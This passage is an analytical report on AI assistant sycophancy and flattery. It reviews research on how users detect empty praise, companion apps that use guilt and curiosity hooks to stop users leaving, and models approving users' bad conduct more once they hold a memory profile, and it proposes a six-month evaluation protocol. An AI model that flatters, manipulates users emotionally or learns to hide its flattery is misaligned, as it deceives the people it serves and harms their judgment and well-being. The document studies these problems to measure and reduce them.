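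Some people will be slow to notice undeserved praise, because they first have to find out that a draft was bad. Ruth might learn this from an angry customer, or perhaps by rereading the draft a week later. It takes longer for good writers, who rarely give the assistant a bad draft to praise, and people who can't tell good writing from bad may believe every compliment. Hardly anyone could work out the exact rates of praise, since telling 95% from 90% reliably would take more than 400 good drafts and as many bad ones, but a handful of bad drafts is enough to show that the praise comes too easily.

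The same reasoning applies to sympathy. If an assistant expresses as much sympathy for a late delivery as for a death in the family, a user who has mentioned both will know that its sympathy depends little on what happened to her.

### From empty praise to a motive

Praise that carries no information isn't necessarily manipulative. When a recorded voice in a lift wishes everyone a pleasant day, few passengers suspect a motive. To suspect one behind the assistant's praise, Ruth needs a reason to think somebody wants something from her. An obvious reason is that the company behind the assistant earns money when she keeps her subscription.

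*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people develop such explanations. Consumers gradually learn what advertisers and salespeople want, what tactics they use and how to cope with them, and use this knowledge to judge both the product and the seller. Ruth has probably met a shop assistant who admired every coat she tried on. Once she sees the morning compliment as the same tactic, she may reinterpret even the early compliments that made her smile.

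Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, tested how people judge a salesperson. Busy customers and unoccupied onlookers both took an ulterior motive into account when it was obvious. When it was less obvious, busy customers were less likely to consider it, and they judged the salesperson to be more sincere than the onlookers did. Ruth reads her compliment while thinking about flour and ovens, so she will probably be slow to question it. Repetition may gradually offset this, because by the sixtieth morning she can spot the compliment without effort.

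People can recognise a tactic without resenting it. *Beyond Skepticism* reports four studies in which using what they knew about persuasion could make people find a seller more credible. Some users may likewise see an assistant's warmth as ordinary good service, as they would a waiter's. Others take it as an insult, as Eastwood (2026) does in the Irish Times column *I’ve told AI countless times to quit that servile tone*. Eastwood complains that the servile tone comes back after every request to stop, and sees in it a bleak view of what people want.

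Roos Vonk's experiments on people who flatter their superiors help explain what gives a flatterer away. In two experiments from *The slime effect* (Vonk, 1998), participants found someone who was pleasant to superiors and unpleasant to subordinates extremely dislikeable and "slimy". In a third, pleasant behaviour towards superiors made participants suspect an ulterior motive, and unpleasant behaviour towards subordinates then confirmed the suspicion. In another, participants noticed the pattern without prompting, however much time they had. In a follow-up, *Differential evaluations of likeable and dislikeable behaviours enacted towards superiors and subordinates* (Vonk, 1999), 129 people judged 20 behaviours and gave less credit for kindness when it was directed at a superior.

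Vonk's flatterers gave themselves away because their kindness depended on the other person's rank. An assistant has no subordinates and is usually pleasant to everyone, so its users rarely see such a contrast, but they could look for one. Ruth might paste in her complaint to the flour mill, and the assistant might call it fair and well argued. If she then pasted the mill's reply into a new conversation as though she had written it and got the same verdict, she would know the approval depended on who was asking. An assistant that grew warmer whenever she mentioned cancelling her subscription would resemble Vonk's flatterers even more closely.

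Suspicion can also mislead people. In the remaining experiment, participants wrongly thought the person had been more likeable towards superiors than towards others. A user who has decided that her assistant is flattering her may similarly remember its compliments on her bad drafts and forget its criticism of them.

### Why the flattered are slow to notice

Vonk's participants were onlookers, whereas Ruth is receiving the compliments herself. In the encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, Vonk explains that onlookers tend to notice flattery quickly but its targets are less suspicious. The flatterer gets what he wants and the target enjoys the praise, so neither has much reason to examine the flattery.

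*Too Naïve to Lead* (Rogers, Sezer and Klein, 2023) reviews several reasons why flattery works better on its recipients than on onlookers. Praise fits the good opinion most people already have of themselves. People also find it hard to dislike someone who thinks highly of them, and may feel they owe something in return for a compliment. Onlookers don't get the same pleasure from the praise and tend to see it as a strategy. In the paper's studies, with 4,612 participants in total, observers often thought that leaders who did favours for flatterers had naively fallen for the flattery.

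Gordon, in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, combined earlier studies and found that ingratiation slightly improved ratings of the ingratiating person's performance and had a larger positive effect on how much people liked them. The effects varied with how transparent the tactic seemed.

People nearly always talk to an assistant alone, so they usually see only the flattery aimed at them. Some will probably never become suspicious, however many compliments they read. A user who sees the assistant flatter someone else should become suspicious sooner. Ruth, for example, might see it tell her apprentice that he, too, was smart to check. The complaints about GPT-4o in April 2025 may have spread so quickly partly because people on social media were reading flattery addressed to somebody else.

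Flattery can still work on people who have seen through it. Scientific American describes experiments by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta on compliments with an obvious commercial purpose. People discounted the flattery when they thought about it, but their gut reaction remained more favourable and better predicted what they intended to buy.

### What companion apps do at goodbye

Users of some companion apps have much better reason to be suspicious. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers did this 200 times with each app, using new accounts or fresh conversations. Two of the researchers checked each reply for attempts to use guilt, curiosity or other emotional pressure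 to keep the user from leaving.

They found such attempts in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. They found none from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the figure to 31%. The paper also calls the goodbyes "real farewells", but a model wrote the user's side of every conversation, so the audit doesn't show how often actual users get such replies.

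In the same paper's chat logs, people said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, depending on the chatbot, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. At the audit's rate, someone who chatted on PolyBuzz every day and said goodbye half the time would get roughly nine manipulative replies a month, which is enough to learn the pattern.

To see whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could then leave or keep talking. The table's last column comes from the imagined-app experiment described earlier, which had 1,137 participants.

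| Reply to the farewell | Extra seconds spent | Extra messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Curiosity ("I want to say one more thing") | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Guilt ("I exist solely for you") | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

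All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The researchers linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, and found no sign that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves. In 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, including one who told the companion, "You take care of yourself too."

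Some of the extra time may have little to do with manipulation. Users have no need to answer the neutral reply, "Goodbye and take care", but several of the other replies strongly invite a response. A harmless question, such as whether the user wanted a reminder for tomorrow, might also have kept people for a while. The experiment didn't include that comparison, so it probably overstates the effect of the emotional pressure itself.

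The curiosity hook is the most troubling reply. It kept people more than twice as long as guilt did. Participants rated it as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, but it didn't make them more inclined to quit. A company that tracked only usage and cancellations would therefore stop using guilt but continue using the curiosity hook.

However, each participant saw only one such reply. In another experiment, the hook worked equally well on people who had chatted for 5 minutes and people who had chatted for 15, but none of them had already fallen for it repeatedly. As with the teasers that OpenAI removed from the ends of ChatGPT's replies, users may learn that the promised extra is seldom worth waiting for. They would then stay for less time, and might resent the hook more.

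### Approval that loses its value

An assistant's approval can become less informative even while a user is learning how far to trust it. Jain and colleagues provide some of the missing rates in their experiment with students' conversations. They based their ten requests for advice on Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it suggested no fault at all. The results are therefore approval rates for bad conduct, much like the rate at which Ruth's assistant praises bad drafts.

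With no information about the user, Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of the bad conduct 30% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 36% and GPT 4.1 Mini 73%. The increases with a memory profile, described earlier, were in percentage points, so Gemini's rate rose by 45 points to roughly 75%.

Suppose Gemini approves of good conduct 95% of the time, which the researchers did not test, and a user thinks it equally likely that she behaved well or badly. Gemini's approval should raise her confidence that she behaved well from 50% to 76% if it has no profile of her, but only to 56% if it has one. If she learned to trust the model's approval in her first week, she could be trusting it too much by the time it had built up a profile of her.

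Some of the results suggest that long conversations can make a model more agreeable even when they contain nothing about the user and nobody at the company planned the effect. To the user, this might still look like a salesman learning her weak spots. Jain and colleagues also gave the models long stretches of unrelated conversation with no information about the user. This raised approval by 9 points in Gemini, close to the 12 points from a student's real conversations, and by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout. The profiles had a much larger effect, perhaps partly because they came with an instruction to personalise.

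Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* has a title that goes a little beyond the work it summarises. The researchers compared answers with and without accumulated context. They didn't track how approval changed from day to day or ask the students whether they had become suspicious. But the students could sometimes tell that context made a difference. They rated pairs of political explanations, one written with their chat history and one without, on how well each matched their own views, and gave the two explanations different scores in 48% of cases.

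### Trust measured more than once

Researchers have started to ask people repeatedly about trust. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed participants in three waves. Their average rating of AI's reliability rose from 4.1 to 5.0 on an eight-point scale, then levelled off at 4.9. But their ratings of its safety, which the paper connects to privacy and data protection, fell to 5.5 in the second wave and 4.9 in the third. A single question about trust would not have shown this split. People can rely more on an assistant's answers while growing warier of what happens to the information they give it. The survey concerned AI in general, so it can't show whether a friendly manner made anyone more or less wary.

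In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), participants rated a chatbot on trust, warmth, frustration and several other qualities after every two exchanges. The chatbot's combination of traits, such as warmth and competence, changed with each pair of exchanges, so a change in trust could reflect the new combination rather than growing familiarity with the old one. If the traits had stayed the same, ratings this frequent could have shown when someone turned against the assistant.

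*CompanionSim* (2026) hints that experience with AI doesn't generally make people suspicious of it. Among 628 Americans, chatbots told to behave like companions scored slightly lower on likability and cognitive trust (roughly, confidence in a chatbot's competence). Claiming a relationship with the user consistently lowered both scores. Yet frequent AI users gave higher ratings for likability and trust than less frequent users did. People who distrust chatbots probably avoid them, so this comparison shows little about how any one person's opinion changes.

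None of these studies tracked the same people week after week to see whether they suspected a friendly assistant of ulterior motives. The claim that suspicion grows with exposure therefore rests mainly on reasoning about how praise adds up and on research about human flatterers.

### Seeming manipulative and being manipulative

Even a complete record of users' suspicions wouldn't establish whether an assistant was manipulating them, because the same behavior can have different motives. Vonk's encyclopedia entry gives the example of helping a friend study for an exam, which is ingratiation rather than kindness if you are hoping to borrow the friend's car.

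An assistant's motive is harder to identify than a friend's. A model may have learned to praise users from raters' preferences, without anyone deciding to flatter customers. It is more practical to ask what the behaviour depends on and how it affects people. An assistant that acts needier when a user tries to leave is doing what a manipulator does, even if nobody intended it and the user is touched.

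People may also grow more suspicious of an assistant without becoming less influenced by it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it less, thought it less objective and were less keen to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But they felt just as well understood, and the warning had no reliable effect on how right they thought they had been or on their willingness to make amends.

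The researchers conclude that a warning can change what people think of a sycophantic assistant without making them resist it, but their results are less conclusive. Participants' belief that they had been right fell by 0.08 standard deviations with this warning and by 0.09 with a stronger one, while their rating of the assistant's objectivity fell by 0.11 with either. Because these effects are so similar in size, the warnings may have weakened the assistant's influence by too little for the experiment to detect. Every participant talked to the sycophantic version, so the experiment also can't show how much of its influence remained. It does show that people can become modestly more distrustful of an assistant without resisting its influence to a useful degree.

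A developer who relied only on whether users felt manipulated could therefore reject good behavior and miss harmful behavior. If Ruth mentions a sore wrist and the assistant suggests seeing a doctor, she may assume that the company is only protecting itself from a lawsuit and rate good advice as insincere. Other users may enjoy a trait that harms them. In the three-week trial of a sycophantic assistant, people felt increasingly understood by it but ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than people who had talked to a neutral one.

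Using people's suspicion as a reward signal in training would be riskier still. The model might learn to flatter them less, or to flatter them in ways they don't notice.

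## How to run a character evaluation over months

Researchers could test whether Ruth would still like her morning compliment in month six by giving some people an assistant that compliments them, giving others the same assistant without the compliments, and questioning both groups for six months. Most of the work would be keeping everything else equal for that long.

### One trait at several strengths

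If the version that opens each reply with a compliment also tells more jokes, a fall in its ratings won't show which habit people have tired of. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial had this problem. Researchers can avoid it by having the model write a plain answer and a separate program add the compliment, so that Ruth's flour calculation is the same in every version. This won't work for a trait such as warmth, which affects the whole answer. For that, researchers would first need a pilot study in which people rate the versions for length, clarity, humour and anything else that should stay constant.

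An evaluation can vary the strength of compliments by changing how gushing they are or how often they appear. Changing how often they appear makes it easier to measure the effect of exposure. The people who use an assistant most see the most compliments, but they probably also like it most, so comparing heavy and light users could make exposure appear to increase liking. If a program randomly assigns people to get a compliment in none, a quarter or all of the assistant's replies, similar people will see very different numbers of compliments. Someone who reads 200 replies a month would see 0, 50 or 200.

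The comparison version should be neutral, not the opposite extreme. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm versions' lead over the cold ones shrank, and more than half of that change came from the cold versions' gains. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalysed a study of an AI that corrected people's misconceptions and found something similar. The corrective AI's advantage over a neutral AI conversation shrank by 15.8 points in two months, but about 62% of that came from changes in the neutral group. Researchers should therefore publish each group's ratings as well as the gap between them.

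Random assignment prevents people who enjoy praise from choosing the version that praises them. It should also balance the groups for past AI use, because someone who has used a commercial assistant every day for two years may already be tired of compliments when the study begins.

The model has to stay the same too, or the effects of an update could be mistaken for a change in users' opinions. Researchers can run a downloadable model on their own servers, though it may be weaker than the assistant people normally use. A company can keep an old version of its own model running. In either case, the team should run the same 100 test prompts on every version each week. A change in answer length or the rate of compliments would show that something had changed.

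### People's own tasks and settings

Participants should use the assistant for whatever they like, whenever they like. Assigned topics would make conversations easier to compare, but people who have no problem of their own to solve may be more patient with small talk. Researchers should pay participants for answering the study's questions, not for chatting, so that anyone who tires of the assistant can stop using it without losing pay.

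Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may use a chatbot differently if they know researchers are logging their conversations. This change in behavior should be about equal across groups, so it matters less when comparing them. Researchers can also keep less of what people write. For example, a program could record that a reply about a spreadsheet opened with a certain compliment at 8.05 on Tuesday, then delete the rest. The log should also include the model version, any stored fact that the reply used, and every change to the settings or the memory. Without these records, researchers couldn't distinguish a person who tired of compliments after 500 of them from one who disliked the first 20.

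Researchers can vary memory in the same study without recruiting many more people. Kirk and colleagues did this by assigning memory separately from friendliness, so the same people served in both comparisons. A study like this could also detect whether memory makes compliments become tiresome sooner, although detecting such a combined effect takes more people than detecting the effect of memory or friendliness alone.

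Every group in a study should have the same personality controls, because the controls themselves may affect people's opinion of an assistant. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot with eight sliders for qualities such as vibrancy and subservience. Participants could move one slider at each turn of the conversation, and they reported greater trust in the chatbot. Some patterns of adjustment were steady, while others changed with the conversation. The sessions lasted about an hour, too short to show how people use such controls over months.

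Suppose 100 people use an assistant that gives compliments. After two months, 70 of them rate it at 68, and the other 30 have come to dislike it and rate it at 45. A version without compliments scores 60. If the 30 can't turn the compliments off, the group averages 61.1, about one point higher than the plain version. If they can, and their ratings recover to 60, the average is 65.6 and the lead is 5.6 points. An analysis of only the 70 who kept the compliments would show a lead of eight points.

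The one-point lead measures the trait, while the 5.6-point lead measures a product that lets people avoid it. The eight-point lead is misleading because it leaves out the people who objected. Researchers should therefore compare people by the version they first received, even if they later changed the settings. They should also ask for a rating whenever someone changes a setting or tells the assistant to stop complimenting them, because otherwise the 45 would never appear in the data.

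### What to ask and when

A single satisfaction score can't distinguish a trait that annoys people from one they no longer notice. The schedule below covers the main possibilities without requiring every participant to answer every question every day.

| Measure | How to collect it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Liking, irritation and helpfulness | Three ratings from 0 to 100 | After about two randomly chosen sessions a week |
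| Predictability | Users pick the real opening line from two | Every two weeks |
| Wanting | Users rate how much they would miss the assistant next week | Every two weeks |
| Suspected motive | An open question, then ratings | Monthly for half the users, and near the end for everyone |
| Dependence and well-being | Established questionnaires | At the start, then monthly |
| Behaviour | Skipped text, changed settings, requests to stop | Every session |
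| Preferred version | Unlabelled choice between two versions | At the start and near the end |

Random timing matters because people who choose when to rate the assistant may do so only when they are delighted or furious. It also avoids tying the rating request to an event, such as the last Friday of a trial.

To test predictability, the program can hold back a reply for a few seconds, show two possible openings, one real and one from a different version, and ask the user which is real. Users who guess at random will be right half the time. If experienced users are right 80% of the time and newcomers 55%, repetition has taught the experienced users what to expect. Researchers can then check whether the users who predict best are also the ones who have come to like the assistant less.

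Questions about the assistant's motives can create the suspicion they are meant to measure. Researchers should begin with an open question, such as "Why do you think the assistant started its reply that way?", and ask about manipulation only afterwards. Asking one half of the participants every month and the other half only near the end would show whether the questions made people suspicious.

Perceived flattery needs its own questions, since people can notice flattery without resenting it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides it into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Participants' overall sycophancy scores were 2.32 standard deviations higher for chatbots designed to be very sycophantic than for less sycophantic ones. The difference for excitement was only 0.46, so a researcher interested in enthusiasm shouldn't rely on the overall score.

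Whether people keep using an assistant after the payments stop is a better test of whether they want it than how much they use it during a paid study. Four weeks after their 21-day trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had kept up their daily activity. Sixty-five people in each group answered. In the chatbot group, 14 had used Replika again, while in the word-game group, 40 had played again. A company that looked only at the 21 days would not have learned that the word games were more habit-forming.

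People's accounts of their own use need checking against records. Zhao and colleagues surveyed participants again two weeks after their experiment on giving up AI ended. The answers suggested a lasting change in how people saw their AI use, but the fall in measured use was not statistically reliable. Records can also be ambiguous. Sadeghi and colleagues mention a software bug that greatly increased page views because users kept refreshing a blank page. A rise in messages to an assistant could likewise mean that people enjoy talking to it or that they have to repeat themselves.

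To choose between versions, each participant sends a request of their own and gets two unlabelled replies in random order, one with a compliment and one without. They then pick the version they want for the following week, and a few, drawn at random, get it. Suppose 300 people in the group that receives compliments choose at both the start and the end. If 60 switch from compliments to plain and 30 switch the other way, 30 fewer people prefer compliments, a drop of ten percentage points. The group that never had compliments makes the same two choices, which shows whether preferences were shifting anyway.

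Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 participants each make ten decisions, some after a chat with an AI, and then say how willing they were to use the same chatbot for a later decision. These answers had real consequences. Making an already flattering chatbot more sycophantic lowered ratings of its usefulness and enjoyment, and there was weaker evidence that it also lowered people's willingness to use the chatbot again. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, a majority preferred the sycophantic assistant, but the alternatives were a neutral one and a challenging one. A study that tests only one strength of flattery could therefore find that sycophancy makes a chatbot more appealing or less, depending on the strength.

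The wording of the question also matters. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people preferred a model's original replies when asked for their immediate preference, but chose a retrained model's replies more often when asked to take self-discovery into account. Researchers should use the same wording at the start and end of the evaluation.

### New and experienced users on the same day

Ruth's ratings might fall in December because she is exhausted by Christmas orders. If so, anyone comparing them with her June ratings would wrongly attribute the drop to the compliment. Engineers at Google faced a similar difficulty with search ads. Showing more ads can look profitable in a short test, but people who see too many poor ads learn to ignore them, which is called ads blindness.

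*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to measure this learning. One is to run two versions for months and then give both groups the same version. Any difference that remains must come from what people saw earlier. This method works well but gives no result until the main experiment is over.

Their other method gives results along the way. Every day, Google drew a new random sample of browsers that normally showed the old version and gave them the new version for that day only. It then compared them with browsers that had shown the new version from the start. Both groups saw the same thing on the same day, so only their past exposure differed. In the notation that Sadeghi and colleagues use for the method, slightly simplified, the learned effect on day *t* is

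δ(*t*) = *T*old(*t*) − *T*new(*t*)

where *T*old is the experienced group's average and *T*new is the newcomers'. Google tracked ten changes to its ads this way and found that users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level. The paths were close to exponential curves, which have the form

γ + α × exp(−β × *t*)

Here γ is the level at which the effect settles, α is the part that fades, and β is how fast it fades. The studies usually lasted about three months.

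*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that ads blindness depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, judged by the ads' relevance and the quality of the pages they linked to. Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search by about half over two years, which helped both users and the business. A short test could have led it to add ads instead. The comparison with an assistant's compliments isn't exact, because Google measured clicks rather than liking. It also measured learning across whole groups, so the method can't show which individuals changed.

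Changing versions daily wouldn't suit an assistant, because users would notice if it was affectionate one day and businesslike the next. A better plan is to start everyone on the same day, randomly assign some people to a plain version for several months while the rest use one that gives compliments, and then switch the first group to the complimenting version permanently. By then, they know the assistant as well as everyone else does and its memory of them is just as full, so only the compliments are new to them.

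Comparing new and experienced users on the same day separates the learned effect from any general decline in ratings. In a worked example, users rate the plain version 60 and the complimentary version 70 on day 1. By day 150, a general decline has lowered everyone's ratings by four points. People who never had compliments now give 56, people just starting on compliments give 66, and people who have had them for 150 days give 57. The experienced group's rating has fallen 13 points since day 1, but four of those points come from the general decline, so the learned effect is 57 − 66, or −9. This reduces the complimentary version's lead over the plain one from ten points to one.

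Sadeghi and colleagues propose a cheaper method that needs no newcomers. It subtracts the change in the plain group from the change in the complimentary group:

δ(*t*) = (*T*(*t*) − *T*(1)) − (*C*(*t*) − *C*(1))

*T* is the complimentary group's average and *C* is the plain group's. In the example, this formula gives (57 − 70) − (56 − 60), again −9. The two methods give different results if something changes how people react to compliments alone. Suppose newspapers report in month four that assistants flatter people to sell subscriptions, and everyone then likes compliments five points less. Newcomers now give 61 and experienced users 52, so the same-day comparison is still −9. This formula gives −14 because it counts the newspapers' effect as wear.

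Sadeghi and colleagues' cheaper method also has less random error if everyone starts together. With *n* people split equally into *k* groups, they calculate a variance of 2*k*σ²/*n* for the same-day comparison and 8(1 − ρ)σ²/*n* for their method, where σ² is the variance of a single rating and ρ is the correlation between one person's ratings at two times. With eight groups and a correlation of 0.5, the same-day comparison has four times the variance. Researchers should therefore use a few large groups of newcomers rather than a separate group for every week.

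*Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of the lost precision by combining all available comparisons and giving more weight to the precise ones. In the paper's simulations, this made confidence intervals half as wide as those from Google's method. Sadeghi and colleagues' method did worst in these simulations because people joined throughout the test and it ignored those who joined late.

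Another check is to switch some experienced users back to the plain version. If their ratings rise above those of users who still get compliments, they had tired of the compliments. If the switch makes no difference, they may have tired of the assistant or of the study. Ratings from the first few days after any switch are hard to interpret, since people may be reacting to the change itself.

### How many people, and for how long

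The basic rating model, with its baseline, first-meeting effect and slope, needs a few additions before it can describe many people at once:

*R* = *b* + *a* × *T* + (*s* + *w* × *T* + *u*) × *n* + *c* + *e*

*T* is 1 for people who get compliments and 0 for people who don't. The slope without compliments is *s*, and *w* is the extra change per session that compliments cause, so a negative *w* means that compliments are wearing thin. *u* is how much one person's slope differs from their group's, *c* covers anything that affects everyone on a given date, and *e* is the remaining noise. Kirk and colleagues fitted a similar model that also accounted for topic and memory.

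The number of people needed in each group to detect *w* with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

*N* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*v*² + σ²/*S*) / *w*²

Here *v* is the standard deviation of *u*, σ is the standard deviation of *e*, and *S* measures how spread out the sessions are. For *m* evenly spaced sessions, *S* = *m*(*m*² − 1)/12. This example uses invented values of 1 point a session for *v* and 15 points for σ. The size of *w* is 0.36, the rate at which Kirk and colleagues' warm versions lost their lead over the cold ones. Each group then needs about 162 people with 20 sessions (*S* = 665), but about 2,840 with 5 sessions (*S* = 10).

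| Difference in slope, points per session | 5 sessions | 10 sessions | 20 sessions | 40 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 2,840 | 450 | 162 | 126 |
| 0.18 | 11,400 | 1,800 | 650 | 500 |
| 0.12 | 25,600 | 4,060 | 1,460 | 1,130 |

Using a neutral version as the comparison would probably halve the difference in slopes, which would quadruple the number of people needed. Kirk and colleagues' estimates imply a gap between moderate and strong friendliness of roughly 0.12, the smallest difference in the table. Each of their five groups had about 400 people, probably too few to detect a gap that small.

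Adding sessions eventually stops helping, because people's slopes vary and only adding more people can average out that variation. Even with unlimited sessions, detecting a difference of 0.36 would require 121 people per group.

The straight-line model also fails over six months. If people's slopes varied with a standard deviation of 1 point per session, their ratings would spread out by a standard deviation of 100 points after 100 sessions, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. A long study should therefore fit a curve that levels off, or compare the groups' average ratings in the last few weeks. If people's typical ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points (also invented) and each person gives four ratings in the final period, detecting a 5-point gap between groups takes about 286 people per group (2 × 7.84 × (20² + 15²/4) / 5²).

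*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), the study that gave a plain chatbot to users of Replika and Character.AI, cites earlier work suggesting that curved patterns take at least four weeks to emerge. That is the minimum for detecting a curve, and finding where it ends could take longer. Google's three-month studies are a better guide to how long people take to settle into new behaviour. Six months would leave time for slower changes and the later groups.

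Whatever its size, the study has to directly compare the groups' trends. In *LLMs as Oracles*, people with a sycophantic AI increasingly consulted it on subjective personal questions over three weeks, and the trend was statistically significant (*p* = 0.03). The trend for people with a balanced AI was not (*p* = 0.19). But a direct test found no sign that the two trends differed (*p* = 0.990), so the results don't show that sycophancy caused the rise.

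### People who stop answering

In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, 88% of people who talked to the corrective AI were still responding after two months, compared with 80% of those who talked to the neutral one. Even a study with a good response rate can lose more people from one group than another, and those who leave a complimentary assistant may be the ones who couldn't stand it.

We can calculate how much dropout could distort the result. Suppose 80% of the complimentary group still answer at the end, with an average rating of 66, while 88% of the plain group answer, with an average of 62. The complimentary group appears to lead by four points. If everyone missing from that group would have given 0 and everyone missing from the plain group 100, the complimentary group would trail by about 14 points. In the opposite extreme, it would lead by about 18. Statisticians call these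 limits bounds, and they are so wide because calculating them requires no assumptions about the missing people.

An exit survey narrows the gap between the upper and lower bounds. When a person hasn't opened the assistant for two weeks, researchers can offer to pay them for answering three questions: how much they liked the assistant, what annoyed them, and why they stopped. If half of the missing people reply, the gap falls from 32 points to 16. When money is short, researchers do better to follow up with a random sample of the people who left, and pay them generously, than to send everyone a reminder that only satisfied users will answer.

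For people who never reply, researchers have to make assumptions and test how much the result depends on them. One method gives extra weight to people who stayed but resembled those who left. A person with a 50% chance of staying would count as two. Another fills in the missing ratings with estimates, then raises or lowers them to see whether the conclusion still holds. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* used both methods. Raising the neutral group's missing scores by up to 30 points left its share of the change between 53% and 64%, so the finding that most of the change came from that group was fairly robust.

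A joint model simultaneously estimates people's ratings and their chance of leaving. It might find, for example, that the weekly chance of leaving is proportional to exp(−0.03 × *R*), where *R* is the person's rating, so that someone whose rating has fallen by 20 points is 1.8 times as likely to leave. The model then accounts for the tendency of people with falling ratings to drop out of the data. It can't help much with a person who was content on Monday, read an infuriating reply on Tuesday and left without rating it, but the exit survey might help.

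Treating missing values as zero makes sense only for some measures. *Living with AI Companions* accurately recorded zero use for 108 people who said they had stopped using chatbots. But a person who has stopped using a chatbot may still like it, and may have stopped for an unrelated reason, such as finishing a dissertation.

Companies also need to measure total use, not only use by the people who remain. Simionato and colleagues simulated a streaming service that puts ads between programmes. In the first week, clicks per active user rose by 0.32. In the long run they rose by only 0.02, while the total value of the service's users fell by 0.70 because the ads had driven people away. Total use can't replace the ratings, though, because people may keep using an assistant they don't like.

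Some people will keep using the assistant but get tired of the questions. They may answer carelessly, or rate the assistant lower because the survey annoys them. Three quick ratings twice a week take about half a minute, which most people will tolerate. Adding a small group that answers only at the start and the end would show whether the regular questions had changed people's opinions.

### Money and replaced models

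Paying participants to answer questions costs much less than paying them to chat. With the schedule in the table of measures, each participant would spend about three hours and twenty minutes answering questions over six months. At the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid, that would cost about £40 each, or £80,000 for 2,000 people. Paying the same people to chat for ten minutes every weekday would cost about £520,000. Neither figure includes staff or the cost of running the model, which could be the largest expense if people use a free assistant heavily.

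A company may also withdraw the model before the study ends. Researchers should ask for a written promise to keep it available, or use a model they can run themselves. If the model has to change, every group should get the new one on the same day. Comparisons between newcomers and experienced users would then still be fair, but a comparison between month two and month five would not be if the change came between them. This is another reason to add compliments with a separate program, which can keep producing exactly the same ones after the model is withdrawn.

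### Consent and dependence

Participants can't give proper consent without knowing roughly what might happen to them. But if researchers told them the study was about whether compliments become annoying, they would watch for compliments from the first day. A reasonable compromise is to explain that the versions differ in manner, that some may flatter, and that the manner may change during the study, and to tell participants who can see which records. Researchers can reveal the rest at the end and let people withdraw their data.

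The compliments should do as little harm as possible. The assistant can praise Ruth for asking a question without telling her that a bad draft is good. A study of sycophantic advice would be riskier, because participants might act on the advice in a real quarrel.

Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button that ended a conversation and alerted the researchers. Participants used it only for technical problems, and 93% said they had enjoyed the study. These results are reassuring about a month of short, scheduled chats, but people who are becoming dependent on an assistant may enjoy using it and have no wish to report their dependence. Researchers therefore need to ask about dependence directly. Mitchell and colleagues list questionnaires designed for chatbots that cover compulsive use, emotional attachment and behavioural dependence. They also warn that software only weakly approximates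 these states when it infers them from what people write, so it shouldn't be used to decide who is at risk.

Evaluators need to start asking participants questions before giving them the assistant. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed up 114 of the 149 people who had completed a five-week study a year earlier. It measured problematic use only at the follow-up, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the 35 people missing from the follow-up had differed from the rest on that measure. In the same sample, the share reporting a mental-health condition rose from 47% at the start to 68% a year later, which suggests that a long study also needs to screen people more than once.

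A stopping rule could apply both to individual participants and to whole versions of the assistant. If a participant scores above a set limit on two monthly checks in a row, or reports losing sleep, work or friends because of the assistant, a researcher contacts them and offers the plain version or a gradual end to their participation. An independent panel also compares dependence between the groups each month and can stop a version for everyone. Checking five times at the usual 5% significance level raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14%. That seems acceptable for a test of harm, because losing data to an unnecessary stop is much less serious than the harm a participant could suffer from a missed problem.

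Ending the study also needs care, because some participants will miss the assistant. Researchers should tell them the end date at the start and, where possible, let them keep using a version of their choice for a while afterward.

### A six-month protocol

This plan tests one trait, compliments at the start of replies, with 2,000 people randomly assigned to five groups of 400. If a quarter of them leave, about 300 will remain in each group, which is enough to detect a difference of about five points under the earlier assumptions.

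| Week | What happens | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone consents, answers the first questionnaires and chooses between unlabelled versions | Records opinions and dependence before exposure |
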